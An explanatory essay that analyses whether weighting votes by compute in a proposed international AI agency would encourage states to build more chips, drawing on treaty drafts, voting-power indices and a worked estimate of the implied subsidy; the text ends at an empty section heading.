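# Whether compute-weighted voting in an AI agency rewards building compute, and how to draft around it

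## What compute-weighted voting is and why it is disputed

Compute-weighted voting gives each member state of an international organisation votes in proportion to the compute attributed to it. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, in practice advanced chips and the data centres that house them. The voting rule comes up in discussions of an international AI agency that would set safety rules for the most powerful systems, check that states and companies follow them and, in some designs, limit how much compute anyone may build or use. Those who hold the votes would decide how strict the agency is. Critics object that weighting votes by compute would reward states for building compute, which the agency may have to restrain.

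Suppose an agency has four members. States A, B, C and D hold 60, 20, 15 and 5 units of compute, where a unit is a fixed quantity of installed advanced chips. Under compute-weighted voting, their vote shares are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. With one vote per state, each would have 25%.

### Why compute is the thing to count

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and compute is much easier to count than the other three. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and stored on a small drive that is easy to hide. Chips are harder to hide in large numbers. A data centre that can train a leading model draws as much electricity as a town and needs a large cooling plant, so an outsider can find it from satellite images and grid records. Specialists also call compute "excludable", because a chip can't be used in two countries at once and a supplier can refuse to sell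 it. Chips come in known models with known speeds, so an inspector can count the chips in a data centre and calculate their total computing power.

Few firms make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could therefore compare the chips a state declares with what a few companies have sold, though this would miss smuggled chips and much of what China makes for itself. A treaty would also have to convert every chip model into a common unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones and a simple count would be misleading.

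A drafter also has to define "attributed". A company with its headquarters in A may own a data centre in C and rent it to customers in B. Votes could follow the territory, the owner or the user, and here each choice favours a different government. Shared facilities are harder to attribute. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, for countries that have few of their own. A compute-weighted rule would have to divide such a pool among its users or ignore it.

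### Where plans for an agency stand

As of early December 2026, no international agency has the power to inspect or limit states' compute. An intergovernmental organisation for AI exists, at least on paper. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. The ministry lists WAICO's aims as cooperation, global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Its announcement doesn't mention inspections, limits on compute or a voting rule.

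The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in 2025, as the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Its proposed contents include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua reported that he asked states to develop the framework within a year. In September, a candidate for his post had gone further and called for AI regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation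 akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

The latest call came on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In it, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails": that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants governments to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The statement proposes no new agency to run the compact.

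Compute-weighted voting is a rule for an agency that does not yet exist. The United States, which has more AI compute than any other country, has leaned towards self-regulation. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump gathered leading executives in September to sign an agreement along those lines. Any voting rule would have to be acceptable to the US government, or the agency would have to operate without US participation.

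### Equal, weighted and veto voting

Under equal voting, each state has one vote, and decisions require a majority, or two-thirds for more important matters. The League of Nations gave every member one vote in its Assembly (KEI, *Voting rights in treaties*, 2024), and the UN General Assembly does the same today.

Under weighted voting, some states have more votes than others, usually according to a formula. The World Bank bases votes on members' shares of its capital, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases them on quotas, which it derives from the size of each member's economy. International commodity organisations use exports and imports of the commodity. Many weighted bodies also give every member the same small number of "basic votes", which reduces the formula's effect. At the IMF, basic votes make up about 5% of the total.

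A veto lets a single state block a decision whatever the others want. Every member has one under a unanimity rule, as at NATO, but only the five permanent members have one in the UN Security Council.

After the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The overview is a rough note that a non-specialist wrote in about twenty hours, taking much of it from conversations with language models, so it is more useful for seeing the options than for judging how well they work. It includes a useful way to compare voting rules from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes. Every rule trades decision costs (the difficulty of passing anything)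 against exploitation costs (the harm a winning side can do to the states it outvotes). Raising the required majority from a half to four-fifths makes decisions harder to reach, but fewer states can be outvoted.

Formal votes are rare in many of these bodies. The boards of the IMF and the World Bank usually decide by consensus, and so does the World Trade Organization, although its rules allow decisions by simple majority. Vote shares still matter, because delegates seeking a consensus know how a vote would go if they failed to reach one.

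### The case for weighting

States join treaties by choice, so a state will stay out of an agency unless it does at least as well inside as outside. This is called the participation constraint. Suppose the four-state agency can limit compute and each member has one vote. B, C and D together hold 40% of the compute but 75% of the votes, so they can pass a limit that idles half of A's chips and none of their own. A can foresee this and has little reason to join, and without A the agency would govern only 40% of the compute. If votes are proportional to compute, A has 60% of them and the others cannot outvote it.

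The General Assembly has already outvoted the United States on AI. In February 2026 it voted overwhelmingly to approve the 40 members of the AI panel, although the United States strongly objected, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a report carried by LexisNexis. The panel can only give advice, so losing that vote did the United States little harm, but losing a similar vote on how many chips American companies may run would harm it a great deal.

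Forethought lists easier recruitment of powerful states as the main strength of weighted voting, and past organisations offer some support for this. Its best example is probably Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which votes followed use of the system. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it wanted the public-relations benefit of an international body and gave up some control to get it. The United States, China, Russia and India are all members of ITER, the fusion energy project, which also weights votes. The European Union has about 45% of the vote there, and no other member has more than 10%. Forethought also suggests, tentatively, that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority because the Authority's members refused weighted voting. This example is weak, because the 1994 terms promised the United States a seat on the Authority's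 council if it joined, and the treaty has stalled in the Senate over much more than votes.

Most of these bodies, such as the World Bank and ITER, give members votes for what they contribute to a common enterprise. An agency with compute-weighted votes would instead give a state votes for the data centres it keeps for itself. Forethought itself asks whether states accept weighting only where members pay in substantial sums. If so, the lending banks are weak evidence of whether B, C and D would accept A's 60%. Commodity organisations are a closer match, since states also export and import on their own account. These organisations had narrow tasks and an easily measured criterion for votes, and compute is at least easy to measure.

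The other argument for weighting is about fairness. A limit on compute falls hardest on the states with the most chips, and those who bear the burden of a rule should have a say in it. This is reasonable but incomplete, because states with hardly any compute also bear the risks of unrestrained AI. According to allAfrica, an interviewer in Barbados asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes. Under a pure compute-weighted rule, Barbados would have almost no vote on how to prevent such an attack. Guterres stated the opposing principle at WAICO's launch: "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

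Weak states have joined bodies with weighted voting before, and so have rich states with small shares of the vote. Britain holds about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the Netherlands about 1%. But developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and Forethought lists lower compliance among its drawbacks. Lower compliance is a serious problem for an AI agency, because a state that joins and then ignores the rules may be little better than one that never joined.

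A veto for A would also meet A's participation constraint, without referring to compute, but it would not help the agency act. With 60% of the votes, A can pass a decision that B, C and D oppose, whereas a veto only lets it block one. Weighting therefore appeals most to those who want the leading state in an agency that can still decide quickly, and who accept that this state will often decide the outcome. Under a two-thirds threshold, A would need B or C, since D's 5% would bring it only to 65%.

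### How close published proposals come

No published treaty draft is known to allot votes by compute. The closest is a plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out this plan under the name "Intelsat for AGI". The note is a work in progress that its author does not plan to take further, but unlike most proposals, it includes a treaty text in plain English.

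Votes in this plan are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries that keep the project's basic rules, whether or not they join, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need a two-thirds majority. Members may not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run) without the project's approval.

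This resembles compute weighting in two ways. The project would spend its members' money largely on data centres and training runs, and the author defends the American 52% as a reflection of American dominance, "especially in AI". But the treaty fixes the founders' shares, so an American company that doubled its data centres would not increase the 52%, nor would a Japanese company that did the same increase Japan's part of the 15%. A later member gains votes by paying into the common project, but not by building at home.

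The plan also shows why anyone drafting a weighted rule needs to specify which shares count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and the agency left their non-voting equity out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting parts, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. A state's voting power depends on the total its votes are divided by, and under compute-weighted voting that total would change every time anyone switched on a data centre.

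### The objection

The objection, in its simplest form, is that tying votes to compute rewards states with influence for building more of it. Companies own most AI compute, so a government that wanted more votes would mostly have to work through them, using subsidies, cheap power and quick building permits. If C does this, its vote share rises and those of A, B and D fall, even though they have dismantled nothing, so each of them now has a reason to build in response. If the agency then has to vote on a limit, the states that built most have the most votes and also the most to lose from it.

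Supporters of weighting can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much. States and companies already build data centres for profit and security, and a few extra votes may not change any of their plans. The objection also rests on the assumption that more compute makes the agency's task harder. That is plainly true for an agency that caps the world's stock of chips, but the number of chips in C may hardly matter to one that only sets standards for testing models.

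## Decide what the agency is meant to restrain

The agency's mandate determines whether more compute makes its task harder. Published proposals include limiting how many AI chips exist, limiting what people do with them, and setting safety standards while letting states build as much compute as they like.

### A limit on the stock of compute

The strictest detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers want governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. Most of the treaty concerns training, but one article also lets its governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each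 year. The limit is meant to stop a state from piling up chips, leaving the treaty and building a superintelligence before anyone can react. It would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth.

A limit on yearly production eventually limits the world's stock too, because AI chips last only a few years. If a chip lasts four years and factories may make 25 units a year, the stock settles at 100 units, the total that A, B, C and D hold in the four-state example. The objection applies in full under such a ceiling, since the voting rule rewards states for acquiring what the agency rations. The total wouldn't grow while the ceiling held, but states would compete harder for each year's 25 units. Each would also have a reason to press for a higher ceiling, or to build as much as it could before the ceiling took effect.

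### A limit on training runs

The MIRI draft mainly limits the compute used to make any one model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that predate the treaty is limited to 10^23 FLOP. States must also declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) and open it to inspectors. But states keep their chips, and companies may keep running existing models for customers.

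*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers an earlier and much shorter draft. Despite its title, it caps the compute behind a single AI system, not the world's stock. The draft prohibits systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate those above 10^21. States must report where their large concentrations of chips are, but the cap doesn't restrict how many chips they own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. It recommends that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee development above a threshold, with the power to pause it.

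Extra compute doesn't directly work against this mandate. C breaks no rule if it doubles its data centres and uses the new ones to answer customers' questions. But a larger stock of compute makes more work for the inspectors. To be sure that nobody is hiding more than one unit, they must account for 99% of a stock of 100 units, but 99.9% of a stock of 1,000.

### Safety standards with no limit on quantity

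Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear power and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. The AI agency would likewise both spread the benefits of the most advanced AI and see that developers build it safely. It would write safety standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help more countries get access to the technology. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, triggers extra scrutiny rather than a ban. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few leading systems.

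A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let states that meet the agency's standards buy advanced chips in large quantities and would deny them to states that don't. More compute would then be a deliberate reward for compliance, and extra votes would only add to it. Under this mandate the objection mostly fails, though more compute would still mean more work for inspectors.

However, Belfield expects the agency to acquire its powers in steps, as the IAEA did, whose model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. If governments later let the same agency limit chips, the states that had built the most compute by then would have the most votes on the limit. A drafter who relies on the mild mandate to justify compute-weighted votes should therefore provide that the voting rule lapses or is renegotiated once the agency gains any power over the quantity of chips.

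### Whether compute is harmful in itself

A general reply to the objection, which would also cover the first two mandates, is that if compute is mostly harmless, a rule that rewards states for having it does little damage. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph argues that regulators should borrow from emissions trading but warns against pushing the comparison too far: "Compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, whereas an hour on a chip can be used to translate a menu or to train a dangerous model. Christoph would cap only the compute used for high-stakes training runs, through tradable permits that cost safer developers less.

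Some people who want to slow AI down even want more compute. Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its co-authors, argues that the two countries should keep building data centres during the slowdown, provided that inspectors can see into them. Developers with spare chips can use training methods that are safer but less efficient. Chips are also easier to guard than algorithms, so progress that comes from compute is less likely to leak to a secret project.

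The same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same pool of hardware. A state that decides to break an agreement can switch its chips to forbidden work without building anything. The time from that decision to a dangerous result is called breakout time, and other states need it to notice and respond.

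Gan models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop trying to make their models more capable but keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. On the first day of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap between their models hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to catch a cheat would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

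Gan also considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This matters for the voting rule because a state in B's position that builds up to A's level to gain votes becomes such a follower. Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates, so the direction of these results deserves more trust than the number of months.

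Forethought's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, makes the same point with larger numbers, estimating that compute would grow about a hundredfold under the deal by 2033. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", the runaway progress that might follow once AI does AI research, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, shortening a year-long process to about two weeks. The Plan A co-author accepts that the extra compute is "dry tinder" and cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously decaying within ten years. The history of arms control offers some support for this pessimism. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended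 in 2023 and expired in 2026.

Plan A's remedy is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, close enough to the rival that each owner would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. (If votes followed territory, Mongolia would end up with a large part of America's.)

The breakout argument revives the objection for an agency that limits training runs. Inspectors can expose a secret violation, but they can't stop a state from openly leaving the agreement, and its declared chips are then as useful to it as any it has hidden. A training limit by itself offers little protection against this. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a very large data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours, and a state with more chips could go further past that threshold in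 the same time. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take those 100,000 chips about four months and a million chips about twelve days.

A state without chips in place would have to build a data centre first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement, because about four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips and the industry that makes them, which might stretch breakout time to a decade or more. They decided that the political downsides and the lost uses of AI would be too great. Their draft allows for technical limits, such as slow connections between chips, which let a data centre run models but make large-scale training impractical. Chips restricted in this way add less to the danger until someone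 rewires them.

A larger stock of chips is therefore a drawback under a training limit, though a smaller one than under a limit on the stock itself. How much it matters depends on how fast a state could switch its chips to a prohibited training run. The concern is weaker for an agency like Belfield's, which doesn't prohibit any training runs.

### When the largest holders set the limits

Even if no state built chips to gain votes, compute-weighted voting would still give control of the limits to the states they bind most. Suppose the four-state agency caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and A's companies want 10^26. Under a simple majority, A can raise the cap alone. Under a two-thirds rule it falls short, but if it adds 20 units while the others add none, it will hold 80 of 120, exactly two-thirds. If B never joins, A needs no new compute, because it already has 60 of 80 units, or 75% of the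 votes. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome.

A may be able to loosen the cap without winning a vote. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year, according to a trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP left unchanged for two years would allow a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the treaty began. Miotti expects the thresholds to come down for this reason and has the parties review them in Geneva at least once a year. A later agency would take over adjusting them, but the article that creates it doesn't say how its members would vote. Under a two-thirds rule, any state with more than a third of the votes could loosen the cap by blocking every reduction.

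A majority can also use the rules against a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that automatically enforce agreed rules, with states voting on updates. A bloc with a controlling share of the votes could pass an update that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. The paper concludes that each major state would have a strong incentive to demand enough votes to block any update on its own.

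The best argument for letting the largest compute holders control the agency is that they won't keep limits they reject. This extends the participation case for weighting from joining the treaty to complying with it. Scher and colleagues assume that great powers will join only if the treaty suits their security and economic interests. Their governing council therefore starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. In an emergency the agency's director can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Plan A gives the two countries a similar position and makes everyone else what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's chips. Under that assumption, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, and would be more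 likely to cheat if the treaty left it too little freedom.

This defence justifies letting A refuse a tighter limit on its own chips, since A may otherwise leave, but not letting it impose a looser limit on everyone else. B also has to follow the rules, and has less reason to if A can raise the cap whenever it likes. The MIRI council protects both of its members from this without counting compute. Compute-weighted votes protect only A, because B's 20% can't block anything under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. To give B a veto as well, the treaty would have to require more than 80% of the votes. At 85%, A and B could each block a change, while A, B and D together could still outvote C.

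A high threshold makes it just as hard to tighten the cap, and a fixed cap gets looser every year. A drafter could write the reductions into the treaty, so that the cap falls by two-thirds a year unless 85% of the votes go to stopping it. A would then have to accept the schedule when it signs, and could not block the reductions later. But inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters as the cap fell, and Scher and colleagues already doubt that inspectors could reliably find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

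## Calculate what extra compute earns in votes and whether it would change what states build

In the four-state example, A, B, C and D hold 60, 20, 15 and 5 units of compute, 100 in all. If D adds 5 units and nobody else builds, D holds 10 units out of 105 and its vote share rises from 5% to 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If A adds the 5 units instead, it holds 65 out of 105 and its share rises from 60% to 61.9%, a gain of only 1.9 points.

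### The marginal vote gain

A new unit raises the builder's own compute, but it also raises the world total, which is the divisor for everyone's share. A state that already holds most of the world's compute therefore mostly dilutes itself. Write s for a state's share before it builds, T for the world total and u for the number of units it adds. Its vote share rises by

(1 − s) × u / (T + u)

For one unit added to a large total, this is very nearly (1 − s)/T, the marginal vote gain. With T at 100, one more unit raises D's vote share by about 0.95 percentage points, C's by 0.85, B's by 0.80 and A's by 0.40.

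The other states lose what the builder gains, each in proportion to its share. When D adds its 5 units, A falls from 60% to 57.1%, B from 20% to 19.0% and C from 15% to 14.3%. A takes nearly two-thirds of the loss and would have to add 7.5 units to get back to 60%. If A, B and C all built enough to restore their old shares, they would add 95 units in response to D's 5, and all four states would have the same shares of the vote as before.

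A state gains voting share only if its compute grows faster, in percentage terms, than the other states'. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. At this pace, the share gained from a one-off purchase soon shrinks. Suppose all four states triple their original holdings every year, and D also buys 5 extra units once. Those units add 4.5 percentage points to D's share at first, 1.6 a year later and 0.5 after two years. Unless the treaty fixes the votes at some date, a state that builds for votes has to keep buying extra compute to keep its gain.

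### Votes and voting power

A larger vote share does not always bring more influence. Under a simple majority, A can pass anything with its 60%, so D's rise to 9.5% changes no decision. A keeps sole control until the others have added 20 units between them, when it holds 60 of 120 and no longer has more than half. Luxembourg was in D's position in the 1950s, when its votes in what is now the Council of the European Union could never affect a result (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

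Petróczy measures influence with the Banzhaf index, which is based on the combinations of members that could pass a decision. A member is critical to a combination if the decision would fail without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. The table shows D's index as it builds compute while the other members' compute stays the same.

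| Units D holds | D's vote share | D's power, simple majority | D's power, two-thirds rule | D's power, 85% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 17 | 15.2% | 0% | 10% | 33.3% |
| 25 | 20.8% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% |

D's vote share rises with every unit of compute it adds, but its voting power changes only at certain thresholds. Under the two-thirds rule, D starts with no power because it and A together hold only 65% of the votes. Once D has added 5 units, A and D together hold 70 of 105, exactly two-thirds, so D is as useful a partner to A as B or C. D's power next changes when it has added more than 12.5 units in total, because A and C together then fall below two-thirds.

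Under the 85% rule, any state with more than 15% of the votes has a veto. A and B have one from the start. D gains one after adding about 12 units, and the first 11 bring it no extra power. But C holds exactly 15%, so the smallest addition gives it a veto. If C adds one unit, its power rises from 12.5% to 33.3%, while D's falls from 12.5% to zero, because A, B and C can now pass anything without D and nobody can pass anything without C.

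States therefore have the most reason to build compute when their vote share is near a threshold. A state just below one can cross it by adding compute, and a state just above one must keep pace with everybody else to stay there. Between thresholds, extra votes bring little. At the IMF, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) reports that the United States held about 33% at the Fund's founding and has 16.5% today, which is still enough to block those decisions. On these figures, the United States would lose its veto if its share fell by two more points, but would gain very little if it rose by two.

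When one state builds compute, states that build nothing can also gain or lose power. If D adds 5 units under the two-thirds rule, A's vote share falls to 57.1% but its power rises from 60% to 70%, because A can now choose among three partners instead of two. Game theorists call this the paradox of redistribution. Petróczy cites a proof that it can occur in every weighted voting system with seven or more voters, and that four voters are enough under a simple majority. Building also creates a free-rider problem. If D adds 20 units under a simple majority and so ends A's sole control, B and C each gain as much power as D without buying any chips, so each of the three would prefer one of the others to pay.

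The Banzhaf index has a serious weakness as a measure of diplomatic influence, because it treats every combination of members as equally likely. For the IMF, Petróczy finds that the United States has 23.26% of the power under a simple majority, well above its share of the votes, but only 2.91% under the 85% rule. Japan, China and Germany also score 2.91% under that rule, although of the four only the United States can block a decision alone. The index is therefore more useful for finding where the steps are than for measuring how much each step is worth. Steps also matter less in a large organisation. With the IMF's 191 members, a threshold of 58% or 60% brings most members' power close to their share of the votes, but an AI agency in which two or three states hold nearly all the compute would be more like the four-state example.

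### The implied subsidy

Votes will change what states build only if they are worth something next to the price of chips. No published estimate of this is known, and the calculation that follows is original and deliberately simple. Let V be what full control of the agency, meaning all the votes, is worth to a state. Let K be the cost of all the compute in the world. One unit then costs K/T. It raises the state's vote share by (1 − s)/T, and if every vote is worth the same, this rise is worth V(1 − s)/T. Dividing the value by the cost gives an implied subsidy of

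V(1 − s)/K

A state with an implied subsidy of 5% should be willing to pay up to 5% more for compute than it would without the voting rule. If full control of the agency is worth a tenth of what the world's compute costs, D's subsidy is 9.5% and A's is 4%. If it is worth a fiftieth, D's is 1.9% and A's is 0.8%. A cap or a compressed formula would reduce the votes gained from each extra unit of compute, which would reduce the subsidy.

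Extra votes are worth more to a state that is close to a threshold. Suppose K is $1 trillion, so that a unit costs $10 billion, and a veto under the 85% rule is worth $6 billion each to C and D. D needs 12 units to get a veto, which would cost $120 billion, so the veto's value covers 5% of the cost. C needs less than one unit, so the veto's value covers at least 60% of its cost. A drafter who calculates only the average subsidy would miss this difference, and should also work out how far each large holder is from the nearest threshold.

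However, an extra unit of compute earns fewer votes each year as the world's stock grows. If a chip lasts four years and the stock triples each year, the unit's votes fall by about two-thirds a year. Over its life it earns about one and a half times its first year's votes, instead of four times. V is then roughly the value of controlling the agency for a year and a half, which is much less than the value of controlling it permanently.

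K is easier to estimate than V. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so 20 million H100s would cost about $625 billion. Chips and servers make up around 80% of a data centre's capital cost, which brings the total to nearly $800 billion at the end of 2025. Companies have since spent several hundred billion dollars more, so a round figure of $1 trillion is probably too low for K today. Using it overstates the implied subsidy.

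### What states have paid for influence

No state has bought control of an AI agency, so an estimate of V has to come from other organisations. Druschke and Nievas describe the capital that members pay into the IMF and the World Bank as a purchase of votes, each at the same dollar price. A vote therefore costs a small economy a much larger share of its GDP. One percent of the IMF's votes costs countries in the poorest fifth of the world's income distribution about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs countries in the richest fifth. At the World Bank the ratio is about 21.

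Chips also cost about the same everywhere, so compute-weighted voting would have the same bias, though a milder one, because small holders gain more votes per unit of compute. Suppose A's economy is twelve times the size of D's, matching the ratio of their compute. Relative to GDP, a unit of compute costs D twelve times as much as it costs A, but it earns D about 2.4 times as many votes. Each extra point of vote share therefore costs D about five times as much of its GDP as it costs A.

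IMF subscriptions are a poor guide to V, though. A member's quota also determines how much it can borrow, so the payment buys access to loans as well as votes. Members can't freely buy more votes either, since changing quotas needs broad consent. The World Bank's main lending arm has called in only about 6% of the capital its members have subscribed, and the rest is a guarantee. Members negotiated these prices, and some would have paid more.

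The benefits of control are easier to see. Druschke and Nievas found that countries in a defence alliance with at least one G7 member draw about 177% more from the IMF than comparable countries without one, and about 80% more from the World Bank's main lending arm. They found no such pattern at the UN, where votes don't depend on money. They describe a strong association and don't claim to have proved cause. The equivalent favours in an AI agency would be approval for a training run, a lenient inspection or a larger chip allowance, and each could be valuable to a state with an AI industry.

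The best evidence on the price of a vote comes from the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms and can't stand for immediate re-election. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid each developing country received while on the council with what it received before and after. American aid rose by 59%, or about $16 million a year, and UN aid rose by 8%, or about $1 million a year. The paper also ranks years by how often the *New York Times* wrote about the council. In the third of years with the most coverage, the extra aid came to about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN, while in the third with the least there was almost none.

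This timing makes vote buying the most likely explanation. Aid rose in the year of a country's election and fell back to its old level soon after the country left, so a lasting rise in its standing can't explain the increase. A country also can't arrange for a war to break out during its term. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which uses voting records from 1960 to 2015, adds that the United States pays for council votes with IMF loans as well as its own aid. A state can therefore use its control of one organisation to buy votes in another, which would add to the value of controlling an AI agency.

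Estimating V from these payments takes some guesswork. The lowest estimate is that a buyer could win over all ten rotating members in a busy year for $530 million. Prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so this is about $1 billion today, or $1.6 billion for a year and a half. The $1.6 billion is 0.16% of K, and D's implied subsidy would be 0.15%.

Scaling up by voting power gives a much higher figure. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by O'Neill that each permanent member has 19.6% of the council's voting power and each rotating member less than 0.2%. If 0.2% of the power costs $53 million in a busy year, all of it would cost about $26.5 billion. After the same adjustments for prices and time, V is about $80 billion, or 8% of K, and D's implied subsidy is 7.6%. Using the average year's $17 million instead, the subsidy is 2.4%.

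The true figure is probably below 2.4%. A great power would be unlikely to pay tens of millions of dollars for nearly powerless votes, so the payments suggest that rotating members matter more than O'Neill's figure implies. Scaling up by that figure therefore exaggerates V. But the twentieth-century Security Council may be the wrong comparison. If governments come to believe that AI will decide who is militarily dominant, they may value control of the agency far more than anything they have paid for at the UN.

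The agency's mandate gives another way to estimate V. If the agency could idle half of any state's chips, and full control would let a state prevent this, V is worth half the state's own compute, or sK/2. The implied subsidy is then s(1 − s)/2, which is 12% for A, 8% for B, 6.4% for C and 2.4% for D. A needs no more votes for this purpose, because it already controls the agency under a simple majority and has a veto under the 85% rule. B's 8% is the most worrying figure in an agency that decides by simple majority, where B has neither control nor a veto. These are upper limits, since they assume that a state without votes would certainly lose half its chips, and the same threat would also make new chips a worse investment. Still, V is highest for an agency that limits the stock of compute, which is also the kind of agency that extra compute harms most. Votes are worth less in an agency that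 only sets testing standards, because it can take much less away from anyone.

Building compute is also a very expensive way to get influence compared with giving aid. One more percentage point of votes would cost D over $10 billion in chips. The extra aid to a Security Council member in a busy year is about $100 million at today's prices, a hundredth of that. A government that wanted only influence would do better to court the other members. It could also spend money on gaining position in other ways, since *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more aid are more likely to win a rotating seat. Extra votes can therefore change a decision to build only where a state nearly wants the data centre anyway.

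### What already drives construction

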